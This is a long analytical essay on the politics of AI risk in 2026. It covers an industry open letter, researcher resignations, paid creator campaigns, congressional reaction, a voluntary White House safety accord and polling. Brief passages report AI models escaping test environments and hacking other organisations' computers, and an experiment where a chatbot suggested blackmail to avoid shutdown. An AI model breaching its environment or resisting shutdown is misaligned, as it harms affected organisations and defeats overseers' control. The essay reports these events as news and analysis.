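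On 28 July 2026, people in the AI industry published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The first signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison reported that the total reached 1,324.

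The letter's wording shows how far organisers will compromise to attract signatories. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi argues that "pace" attracted people who would have refused to sign a call to "pause" or "stop". He also thinks the organisers were deliberately vague about the danger. Nate Soares, whose Harvard talk on extinction had moved some of his audience, objects to the vagueness. He points out that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean security faults, while some signatories meant the end of humanity. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research "accelerates out of control".

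The phrase spread quickly. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called for "initiatives to pace the frontier" and asked companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify. The five legislators, including Wiener, had sponsored laws in New York, Illinois and California. Amodei used the phrase in the title of an essay that month. In November an opponent, Thayer (2026), used it in *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, which argued for aiming AI at medical research instead. The signatories had changed the terms of the debate, at least among people already following it.

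Their effect on the federal government is harder to find. Shortly after the letter, Trump suggested that he might impose further controls on AI, Semafor reported. But a week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, which explains Trump's suggestion at least as well. The administration had also been restricting the release of some advanced models for two months, according to Fortune (2026).

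The letter was not entirely independent of the AI companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic had called on 4 June for a way to coordinate a pause. It also reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language and had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The government was therefore also hearing the same request in private, and outsiders can't tell whether the letter or those conversations mattered more.

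On 12 September Amodei called for companies and governments to slow AI development. Altman and Musk agreed with his concerns. Their three companies build most of America's leading models (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would lose the race to China (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). On 14 September Trump said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

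Amodei had dinner with Trump on 27 September, but the president still opposed a slowdown, according to *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development* (Kitson, 2026). Two days later, Trump and AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments. Congress remained divided and had passed nothing. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought major legislation unlikely before a serious incident.

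### What a signature is worth

As critics of these letters say, signing requires almost no sacrifice from most signatories. Kate Adamala gave much stronger evidence of sincerity when she gave up her work on mirror cells. Employees who contradict their industry risk more than most signatories do. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 267 did so anonymously (akrolsmir, 2026), so nearly a quarter may have expected consequences if they were named.

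A more damaging complaint is that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all went on building more powerful models after signing a warning about extinction. Some critics conclude that such warnings serve their companies. The executives reply that any company that stopped alone would lose its place to a less careful rival, while all of them might be safer if everyone slowed down. This collective action problem is real and explains why they appeal to governments, but it doesn't excuse them from steps they could take alone without falling far behind. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down.

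Signatories also disagree about remedies. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. Many said they did not expect a pause or share the most extreme fears expressed in the letter, but wanted to draw attention to AI's dangers more generally. Bannon and Rice would probably favor different laws on superintelligence. A long list of names can therefore put an issue on the agenda but give officials little help in choosing between proposals.

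The organisers' best reply is that the letters create common knowledge: people know about a concern and know that others know about it too. A researcher who stays silent for fear of ridicule may speak up after seeing that Hinton and the heads of rival companies share the worry. This is the reputational part of an availability cascade. The Center for AI Safety said in 2023 that one of its aims was to create common knowledge, and the White House's change of tone that spring suggests it had some success.

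Letters may also help politicians justify acting. One reader of thezvi, who occasionally speaks to policymakers, commented that policymakers know they can't judge the technology themselves, so a credible public signal lets them take "a much wider variety of actions". An anonymous comment is poor evidence, but Sunak and von der Leyen did use the extinction statement in roughly this way. Such justification only helps politicians who already want to act, and Trump did not want to slow the industry down.

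Another reader argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days. By contrast, *Pacing the Frontier* did not threaten a work stoppage, and its first-day signatories made up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI divisions.

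## Have online creators and viral resignations changed AI policy?

*Pacing the Frontier* collected more than a thousand signatures from people in the AI industry. Six weeks later, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X, where his explanation drew more than 100 million views within days. By then, groups worried about AI had begun paying YouTubers and TikTokers to warn people who would never read an open letter.

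### Paying for an audience

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk from AI seriously, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. People trained with that money went to work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on relationships.

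ControlAI, a British non-profit, got far more views by funding other creators' videos than from its own YouTube channel, whose videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026. One video that it paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million, each about 200 times the channel's total. These figures mostly measure audiences that the creators already had, and they don't show how many viewers accepted the warning.

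Other groups fund creators over a longer period. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, has supported 30 projects since 2025 and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month. In Berkeley, California, the Frame Fellowship trained about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60 percent of their posts concerned AI's impact on society, a topic that included automation at work as well as extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly talks about AI and jobs to an audience that is about 70 percent women. She thinks many of them would not otherwise hear from the AI safety movement.

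A hired creator may not share the sponsor's view. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposite view seriously. ControlAI paid to reach his viewers but did not get his full endorsement. That is probably good for viewers, but it makes the episode a weaker appeal than one might infer from its view count.

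Creators also learn quickly which wording attracts people. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video got few views until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail from the research paper. It then got 10 million views. The doom message in the 63-country climate experiment also got people to share it, but it did not increase the effort they made. A campaign that chooses titles by view count may drift towards messages that spread widely but achieve little.

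Viewers need to know who paid for a sponsored warning in order to judge it. YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotions, and American regulators expect influencers to disclose payment when they endorse a product. Those consumer rules are a poor fit for warnings about extinction, which don't promote a product. Grants and fellowships are also harder to notice than sponsorship of a single video, because they pay for weeks or months of posts that look like a creator's ordinary work. Creators could make the funding clear by naming the funder in every video the money helped to make. Disclosure might make the campaign somewhat less persuasive, but it would do much less damage than viewers finding out about the payment later.

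No public record yet connects a creator campaign to a law. The legislator most closely linked to creators is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, who appeared with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer, in a viral video about superhuman AI and gave Green an interview. He chose to appear, so he was presumably already interested. Years of videos may have made people readier to believe Coxon, but nobody appears to have surveyed viewers before and after they watched.

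### Four people who left

Hinton, Leike, Sharma and Coxon resigned from leading AI companies and warned the public about the technology. Lichtenberg gives figures for the three who posted their warnings online.

| Who left | Company and date | Audience for the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI | Google, May 2023 | Newspaper interview, with no comparable count |
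| Jan Leike, who helped lead work on controlling future systems | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, of the safeguards team | Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI | Anthropic, September 2026 | More than 100 million views within days |

Hinton was by far the most eminent of the four, and he left to speak freely. He put the odds of a catastrophe caused by AI at 10 to 20 percent. Leike made a narrower complaint, that OpenAI had let safety take "a backseat to shiny products". Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril".

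Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. On 8 September he wrote that neither of his former employers was acting responsibly, that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, and that the people building it believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave up his shares in the company, which is better evidence that he was sincere than a signature would be, but not better evidence that he was right.

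The view counts are only roughly comparable, because X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, whether or not they read it, and the figures cover different periods. But Coxon's audience was so much larger than Leike's or Sharma's that these problems can't explain the gap.

### Why Coxon's post spread

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to make AI do what people intend, publicly said Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other safety researchers there, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also publicly supported Coxon's account. Coxon was harder to dismiss as a disgruntled departing employee because people still at the company agreed with him. However, BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters report,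 describes the post as spreading rapidly and Hubinger as joining in later, so his support probably explains more of the political reaction than of the post's initial spread.

Opposition to data centres had also made the public more hostile to AI companies. Several polling series show that this opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg contrasts this with 2023, when Hinton had no public backlash to build on. But Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, and the resignation drew only about a million views. People who object to higher electricity bills also do not necessarily believe that AI could cause human extinction.

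Recent incidents fit the timing better. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that AI models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases into other organisations' computers. Nobody died, but people, including members of Congress, could now cite real examples of AI escaping control, which Hinton, Leike and Sharma had lacked.

*Pacing the Frontier* doesn't fit this explanation well. Its signatories included people far more senior than Coxon, and it came out a week after OpenAI's first disclosure, yet it caused far less uproar. This may be partly because the letter used the phrase "emerging risks" to attract signatures, while Coxon said that everyone might die.

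The remaining possible explanation is chance. Lichtenberg cites research finding that trivial events often start cascades. A few large accounts may happen to share one post early and miss a nearly identical one. Coxon told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response, and he attributed it to "the moment being ripe" (*Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026).

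The incidents probably explain why a warning could do better in September than in February, and chance may explain why this particular warning did. Four resignations that differ in so many ways can't confirm either explanation. X's records could help by showing whether the post spread widely before Hubinger and the politicians responded.

### Congress reacts

The reaction in Washington was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to BNN Bloomberg, and it drew in politicians who don't often argue about AI. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, asked for a special session of Congress. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. But no US federal response so far binds an AI company.

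| Response | Date in 2026 | Symbolic or binding |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers call for urgent action | From 9 September | Symbolic |
| Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | By 11 September | Would bind if passed |
| Pro-Human Assembly in Washington | Mid-September | Symbolic |
| White House accord with six companies | 29 September | Symbolic, since it is voluntary |
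| White House task force on AI | October | An official body, with no new duties for companies |
| Voters restrict data centres | 3 November | Binding, but local and not about AI models |
| Deadlines for the accord | 3 December | Symbolic, with no penalties |

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee on AI, while Sanders and Casar wanted to stop the most advanced AI work.

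Some of this activity began before Coxon's post. Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on that legislation "for quite a while". Coxon can't have started the bill, though he may have made its sponsors more eager to talk about it.

The calendar and the Republican leadership both made quick action unlikely. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess and the midterm elections. Speaker Mike Johnson scheduled a bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one on AI. In Kingdon's terms, people had recognised a problem and had proposals ready, but the politicians who controlled the agenda lacked the will to act. Many Democrats spoke of dealing with AI in 2027, if they won.

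Not every Democrat found Coxon persuasive, either. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke anonymously, thought he was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, mainly so that staff would not have to learn the subject.

A week after Coxon's post, the Future of Life Institute held its Pro-Human Assembly, which brought Sanders together with Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that several hundred people attended. An event of that size takes longer than a week to organise, so it was probably not a response to Coxon, though he gave it good publicity. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Bannon thought Congress would be too slow and called for executive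 action. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

Sanders did not get the treaty he sought. By early October Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Bannon got executive action, but it was much milder than he wanted.

### The accord of 29 September

Three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

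A company first monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An outside auditor makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

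Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still decide how much oversight they will have.

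The best argument for crediting Coxon is the timing. Within a week of his post, Amodei called for a slowdown, which Coxon welcomed on national television as a substantial step towards what he wanted. On 14 September Trump was still saying the country needed only a smart president, but two weeks later he was asking companies to accept outside auditors. Republicans also faced an election in which visibly responding to public worry could only help them.

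However, the accord's contents suggest that the incidents prompted it. It asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects that wording with the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Neither mentions Coxon, and the accord does nothing to slow the kind of race towards superintelligence that he had warned about.

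The voluntary approach also predated Coxon's post. Trump signed an order on 2 June, and his administration drew up a confidential framework under it for reviewing the most advanced AI systems. Campaigners complained about the secrecy in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) on 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned. Officials are unlikely to have written the framework in a day. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also reportedly planning their own standards body.

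Trump's public statements don't support the case for Coxon's influence either, since he continued to dismiss warnings about extinction. The uproar may have hastened the signing or made the White House want a ceremony, but it probably wasn't the source of the policy. Dated drafts of the accord would be the best test. If officials were already discussing auditors and board committees in August, Coxon's influence was small. If the idea first appeared in the week after Amodei's letter, the case for his influence would be much stronger, because his resignation may have prompted the letter.

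The accord has had some follow-up, unlike many symbolic actions. In early October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, or until about the end of January 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Besides addressing safety, the task force is meant to prevent "overregulation", according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

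On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to set up its internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and reviews by company boards.

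A voluntary pledge can still change what companies do. By early January, outsiders should be able to see whether all six companies have named an auditor. It will take longer to learn whether the auditors can examine the models they need to, publish their findings, or delay a release. If the auditors lack those powers, the companies could meet every deadline without changing much.

### Opinion before and after

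In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults taken in September, within a week of Coxon's post, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17 percent who thought it almost certain. The timing alone does not show that his post influenced these views. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports that 48 percent wanted a pause in development and 31 percent wanted it to continue. About half thought that the AI leaders giving such warnings believed them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

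But similar majorities existed a year earlier. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to the SmarterArticles blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 53 and 63 percent is not evidence of a change. Wording matters a great deal. In a third poll, taken three months before Coxon's post, only 27 percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely.

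Quinnipiac University provides the best comparison because it asked the same question before and after the most widely seen warning about AI. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53 percent, which Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls little changed. Opinion had therefore soured before the warning and did not measurably sour further after it.

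That question is about daily life, so people could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Quinnipiac also found 73 percent concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but published no earlier figure for comparison. When people had to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own, which was Coxon's main fear.

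Polls on the pace of AI show no sign of a jump in worry either. In May, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In October, 64 percent said so in an AP-NORC poll (Bull, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Different pollsters ran the two polls, so the lower figure does not show that worry fell.

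Support for regulation was high in both periods. In August, 59 percent wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In late September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. The Rutgers question presented the tradeoff with innovation more directly, since it offered minimal regulation as the way to promote innovation.

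The larger gap in the evidence concerns how highly voters prioritize AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the poll of 3,008 voters in which 27 percent expected extinction. Only 6 percent of all voters placed AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity ranked at least two other problems above it. Nobody appears to have published new results for the same question since September, so we can't tell whether Coxon changed voters' priorities, where a warning had the most room to make a difference.

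Concern has also begun to follow political lines. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried that AI would end humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Climate change divided Americans in much the same way. Bannon's appearances beside Sanders have evidently not prevented this split. The divide is still smaller on remedies. In the Politico poll, 44 percent of Trump's voters supported a pause, compared with 58 percent of Kamala Harris's voters.

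### What the midterms changed

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, says this was not "the AI election" and that AI seems to have decided few votes outside some local contests. Voters were angrier about prices, corruption and the conflict with Iran. If they still remembered Coxon's warning eight weeks later, it rarely determined how they voted.

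AI affected election results where it had become a local issue. Voters approved bans or restrictions on data centres in at least 38 places, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by technology journalist Casey Newton. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after promising to immediately halt new data centres. Groups that spent heavily to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry achieved almost nothing.

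These restrictions are binding, and they came more from neighbours' objections to noise, water use and electricity prices than from fear of extinction. In the late 1960s, suburban protests helped scientists who opposed missile defence by getting Congress interested. Local opposition could help AI campaigners too, but Newton points out that companies can build data centres in another state or country.

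The election mainly changes who controls the agenda. From January 2027 the Democrats will run the committees, which can demand documents and testimony from AI companies. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that they are preparing many bills on AI and data centres, after the Republican Congress declined to pass restrictions. Casar, who announced the pause bill with Sanders, called the results an early tremor of "a much bigger AI earthquake". The lawmakers who responded to Coxon in September will have a second chance to act.

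Democrats will still need Republican votes. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 senators, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and about 290 representatives. Hashim still predicts that a bill on the most advanced models will pass in the first months of 2027, and thinks Trump might sign it.

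A bill that only made the accord's audits compulsory would have the best chance of passing, because six companies and the president have already endorsed them. The pause that Sanders and Casar want would require Trump to reverse his position. If Congress passes a law, comparing its sponsors' drafts from before and after 8 September would show whether Coxon's warning changed what they asked for.

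## How do governments and opponents reinterpret a warning?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wanted AI companies to stop racing towards systems that could improve themselves. Three weeks later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", partly to reflect its "limitless opportunities". Both men expected AI to become extraordinarily powerful but drew opposite conclusions.

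A government may accept the danger described in a warning and use it to justify a policy it already wanted. Opponents may attack the people who issued the warning and say little about the danger. People who also distrust the technology may argue that the scientists are warning about the wrong danger.

### AI's power as a reason to race

In 1985 the Pentagon used nuclear winter to argue for the new weapons and missile shield it was already planning. A *Reason* article that year called Sagan the idea's "leading prophet". It made the same case and also argued for the neutron bomb, which relies more on radiation than on blast and fire.

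The equivalent argument about AI is that if the technology will be as powerful as scientists warn, America can't let China develop it first. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. In his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump accepted that advanced AI raises new national security concerns but rejected "overly burdensome regulation". In September he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

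Trump's policy predates the warnings he now uses it to answer. He revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, 20 months before Coxon resigned. His argument may still be sincere and correct. If China would press on whatever America did, an American slowdown would give up the lead and leave most of the danger in place. But this assumes that China would refuse a deal, and Trump has rejected calls to find out whether it would. The weekend before Trump's post, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

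Some of the people who warned about AI had also promoted the idea of a race with China. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for strict controls on chip exports so that democracies would stay ahead of China. A politician who hears both that AI could be catastrophic and that China must not lead in it can easily act on the second point and ignore the first.

### Renaming AI

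Trump signed the renaming order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September, the same day as the voluntary safety accord. It covers agencies' letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. A week before signing the order, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super".

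*Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development". Amodei had called for a slowdown 17 days earlier, but the timing is the only public evidence that the order was a response to such calls. Trump's own explanation is also plausible, because he has renamed a gulf and a lake that were not the subject of any scientific warning.

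Whatever the motive, the order broadened the meaning of a word that campaigners were using. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence concerned only AI far beyond human ability. The order uses "Super Intelligence" for everything federal law already defined as AI, including any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations for goals that people set, such as a program that suggests films. Anyone who asks a federal agency to help ban superintelligence may now have to explain that they mean only AI far beyond human ability.

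The new meaning has not spread far. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found both terms on government websites, and half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use the new term only for systems at or near superhuman ability, and Senator Bernie Sanders still wants to ban superintelligence in the old sense.

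Nobody appears to have tested whether the new name makes people more or less worried. It could easily do the opposite of what Trump wants, since a machine that sounds fake is less frightening than one that sounds superhuman. On 4 December he said that "sometimes it might be too super" and "we have to be a little bit careful".

### The George C. Marshall Institute

Attacks on the messenger have a longer history, and in the best-known example scientists attacked other scientists. The physicists Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984. Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that James Hansen later ran, Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, and Nierenberg directed a leading centre for ocean research. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, made the institute famous.

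The founders wanted to defend Reagan's planned missile shield against the many physicists who thought it would not work. By 1986 about 6,500 scientists had pledged to refuse money for research on it. Jastrow accused the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed the shield, of letting politics distort its calculations. He had a point about one number, because the group had greatly overestimated how many laser satellites a shield would need and later lowered its figure. Oreskes and Conway also describe how the institute pressed public television stations to balance a programme critical of the shield. It relied on the Fairness Doctrine, which required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial subjects.

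The institute's link to the nuclear winter dispute is looser. Russell Seitz, Frederick's cousin, published a long attack on the theory in *The National Interest* in 1986, arguing that its promoters had put politics before science. Oreskes and Conway treat his article as part of the same story, but family ties and political sympathy do not prove that the institute directed it.

In 1989 the institute's three founders published a climate report in its name that attributed most of the recent warming to the Sun, and they briefed officials in President George H. W. Bush's White House. Oreskes and Conway found that the report reproduced only part of a graph by Hansen's team, omitting the part in which carbon dioxide, volcanoes and the Sun together matched the temperature record well. They think the founders acted mainly from ideology, as Cold War anti-communists who came to see environmental regulation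 as a threat to economic freedom.

Some critics of this history have a stake in it. Two of the institute's executives, William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter, replied that Oreskes and Conway had attacked the character of three distinguished men, all dead by then, on weak evidence. Oreskes and Conway had argued that Nierenberg, who chaired a 1983 National Academy report on climate, steered it towards complacency. His son Nicolas and two co-authors went through the report's records and concluded that its cautious message reflected what the committee, which included prominent climate scientists, believed at the time. Nicolas had an obvious family interest, but the dispute is about documents that other historians can read.

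The sociologist Reiner Grundmann raised an objection that matters more for studying policy. He thought the book was well researched but too black and white, and said it assumed that governments would act once the public understood the science. The Senate's unanimous 1997 vote against a costly climate treaty supports him, because the vote can be explained without a campaign of doubt. Oreskes and Conway show convincingly that the institute's founders misrepresented some of the science, but they give much less evidence that climate policy would have been different without the institute. The institute may have given officials who already disliked the cost a respectable reason to wait.

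### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that Americans distrusted AI because of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money came from a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The largest funder by far was Open Philanthropy, the organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

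Sacks was right that a few wealthy people had paid for much of the work on existential risk from AI, but that doesn't mean they created the public's distrust. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs, which are not the donors' main concern. The Seismic Foundation also found that people ranked existential risk last among their concerns about AI, and the backlash of 2026 had much to do with data centres and electricity bills. The poll can't isolate the effect of the donors' money, because China and the United States also differ in their media, politics and recent economic growth. Weiss-Blatt's description of a "top down" movement fits the movement's influence on universities and officials better than its influence on voters.

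Who funds a warning does not show whether the warning is true. The same applies to the Marshall Institute's report, so the altered graph is stronger evidence against it than the founders' politics are.

By September 2026 the attack had become more personal. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), Trump put fears of an AI takeover on a list of "hoaxes" that included climate change, the investigation into his links with Russia and his impeachments. (*Reason* had similarly grouped nuclear winter with Rachel Carson's warnings about pesticides and Paul Ehrlich's about overpopulation in 1985.) Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election.

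Later that month, a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo accused effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to the movement's interest in animal welfare. The memo named Amodei as one of the people who built the network, though he says he is not a member. Even so, within a week he had dined with Trump and signed the accord at the White House.

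### Influencers on the other side

The AI industry's allies paid for their own messages. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the political fund Leading the Future had launched an offshoot, Build American AI, to promote federal rather than state regulation. In May 2026, Taylor Lorenz of WIRED reported in *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* that Build American AI was funding social media posts. ("Dark money" is political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors.) Leading the Future had $100 million and support from technology figures affiliated with companies such as OpenAI and Palantir.

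The campaign began with lifestyle influencers who praised American innovation. It then encouraged creators to talk about what China's progress in AI could mean for American jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*. So the campaign also used fear, but it presented China as the danger and American AI as the remedy. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the same network ran an advertisement for a Texas congressional candidate that praised technology investment to "defeat China" and never mentioned AI.

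AI safety groups also pay creators, so it would be inconsistent to object only to the industry's payments. A fairer test is whether creators disclose who paid them. One influencer in WIRED's report labelled her post as an advertisement but did not say who had paid for it, so viewers could not tell that an industry group was behind it. The sums also weaken Sacks's portrayal of an industry outspent by its critics. The Future of Life Institute planned to give creators $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million over a year. That is a little over 1 percent of Leading the Future's $100 million, though much of that fund was for elections.

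Some investors claimed that China was paying Americans to oppose data centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the theory spread quickly among wealthy technology investors "despite a lack of evidence". There is some Chinese influence in American debates about AI infrastructure, but the investors could not connect it to the local opponents they named.

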